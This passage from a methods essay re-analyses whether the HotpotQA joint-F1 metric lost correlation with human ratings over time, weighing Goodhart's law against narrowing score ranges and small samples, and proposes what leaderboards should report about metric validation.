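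Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by correlating joint-F1 with human ratings separately for systems submitted in different 12-month periods. The periods labelled in Schuff's dissertation run from January 2019–January 2020 to January 2021–January 2022. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low or negative, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that joint-F1 became less valid over time.

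Each period contains few systems, according to the submission dates on the HotpotQA leaderboard. The table lists the systems in each period, including both of the months named, with Kendall's τ-b between joint-F1 and the published average ratings. Correctness uses the first version's figures. The original analysis probably used individual participants' sessions, which would give less extreme values but would not add systems.

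| Period | Systems | Usability | Utility | Consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019–Jan 2020 | DecompRC, GRN, SAE, HGN | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Jul 2019–Jul 2020 | SAE, HGN, Longformer, IRC | 0.55 | all tied | −0.18 | 0.91 |
| Jan 2020–Jan 2021 | Longformer, IRC, AMGN, S2G-large | 0.18 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Jul 2020–Jul 2021 | AMGN, S2G-large, Text-CAN | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
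| Jan 2021–Jan 2022 | S2G-large, Text-CAN, FE2H on ALBERT | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Correlation declines over the first four periods, but then jumps back to perfect for usability and consistency. With three systems and no ties, τ can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, and a random order gives −1 one time in six. FE2H on ALBERT also arrived on 28 January 2022, so a strict 12-month period would exclude it, leaving only two systems.

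The halved correctness averages for AMGN and DecompRC may have made the decline look worse. If the analysis used them, they would have raised the first correctness value in the table from 0.67 to 1.00 and lowered the third from 0.33 to 0.

The systems also became more alike. Joint-F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 in the first period but only from 0.66 to 0.74 in the fourth. A narrower range lowers correlations even if a score is as valid as before.

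The ratings also rose while developers pursued the score. Between the first and last periods, average joint-F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72, average usability from 81 to 91 and average utility from 5.8 to 6.2. Most of the gain in utility came early, however. HGN already had 6.3 in September 2019, and no later system clearly beat it. This plateau could be an effect of Goodhart's law, or the ratings may have had little room to rise on a seven-point scale.

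### Telling the explanations apart

If developers have learned to raise joint-F1 without helping users, newer systems should get lower ratings than older ones with the same joint-F1. Three pairs of systems in the study allow a rough check. IRC is 15 months newer than GRN and has almost the same joint-F1, but it got higher ratings on all four qualities in the table. Text-CAN matched or beat SAE on all four, with a slightly higher joint-F1. S2G-large got slightly lower ratings than HGN on all four, despite its higher joint-F1. These comparisons show no clear sign of Goodhart's law, but they are too few to rule it out.

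A proper test would need many more systems, including old and new ones with similar scores. The same people should rate all the systems on the same questions, without knowing which are new. Researchers could then predict the ratings from joint-F1 and submission date. If newer systems got lower ratings than older ones with the same joint-F1, that would support Goodhart's law, since a narrow range of scores should not produce this difference.

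LocA would be a useful control because the leaderboard never ranked systems by it, so nobody was trying to raise it. If a correctly calculated LocA lost its correlation with the human ratings as quickly as joint-F1 did, efforts to raise joint-F1 would be an unlikely cause of the decline. Researchers could also pick groups of old systems that are as close together as the new ones. If joint-F1 ranks those just as badly, the narrow range is enough to explain the decline.

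Simply comparing correlations from two periods takes a lot of data. By the Fisher method, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in τ from 0.5 to 0.2 would require about 60 systems in each period, but the main HotpotQA leaderboard has fewer than 80 entries in total.

### Newer systems and older scores

Summarization provides better evidence that automatic scores track human ratings less well when systems are good. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries that people and four language models had written for 48 documents. The automatic scores correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, probably in part because the models' average ratings all fell between 4.07 and 4.82 out of 5.

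Another part of the explanation may be that the references were no longer better than the summaries being scored. Claude 3.5's average ratings equalled or exceeded those of the human-written summaries on all four qualities. When a system writes as well as the people who wrote the references, differing from a reference no longer indicates a worse summary.

Oliva and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries but reference-based scores rated them lower. A narrow range can weaken a correlation but shouldn't reverse it, so the scores seem to have penalised something that people liked. A score may therefore need re-testing when a new kind of system appears, even if nobody has tuned a system to raise it.

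### What to report

The checklist below covers what a reader needs to know to judge an automatic score on a leaderboard. The right-hand column gives this information for the HotpotQA study.

| Report | For the HotpotQA study |
|---|---|
| Answer and explanation scores in separate columns | FE2H on ALBERT: answer-F1 0.844, supporting-fact F1 0.891 |
| The systems on which the score was validated | Ten real systems from February 2019 to January 2022, with joint-F1 from 0.45 to 0.77 |
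| The people and the task | US crowdworkers judging answers to general-knowledge questions |
| The correlation with each rating, and its uncertainty | Joint-F1 and utility: τ = 0.08, 95% interval −0.42 to 0.54 |
| A human-rated sample, with the individual ratings | 125 ratings per system on each statement; individual ratings not available |
| The date of the last validation and what will prompt the next | Ratings first published in October 2022; no date or trigger set |

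The uncertainty reported for a correlation should reflect the choice of systems and raters. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which presents a method for generating automatic scores, reports τ with 95% intervals over five runs. For the best existing score the interval is ±0.00, presumably because that score gives the same result every time. The interval does not measure how the correlation would change with other systems or raters. More usefully, *AutoMetrics* reports results on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data separately, and tests whether its scores fall when the output gets worse. They fell in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance.

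A new leaderboard cannot meet all these requirements from the start, because it has no systems to test. Schuff and colleagues accept a "grace period" in which the organisers assume that their scores work, as long as they validate them once there are a handful of systems. They also recommend that people regularly rate at least some submissions. Each round of ratings should include two or three systems from the previous round. If the ratings of those systems change, the new raters are probably stricter or more lenient, and the organisers can allow for this when they judge the new systems.

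Schuff and colleagues suggest re-testing when the user population changes or when the human ratings start to correlate differently with one another. A simpler rule would be to re-test when a system scores higher than any in the validated set. On HotpotQA, that rule would have required a new test in June 2022, when Smoothing R3 passed FE2H on ALBERT with a joint-F1 of 0.767. This was four months before the first version of the study appeared.
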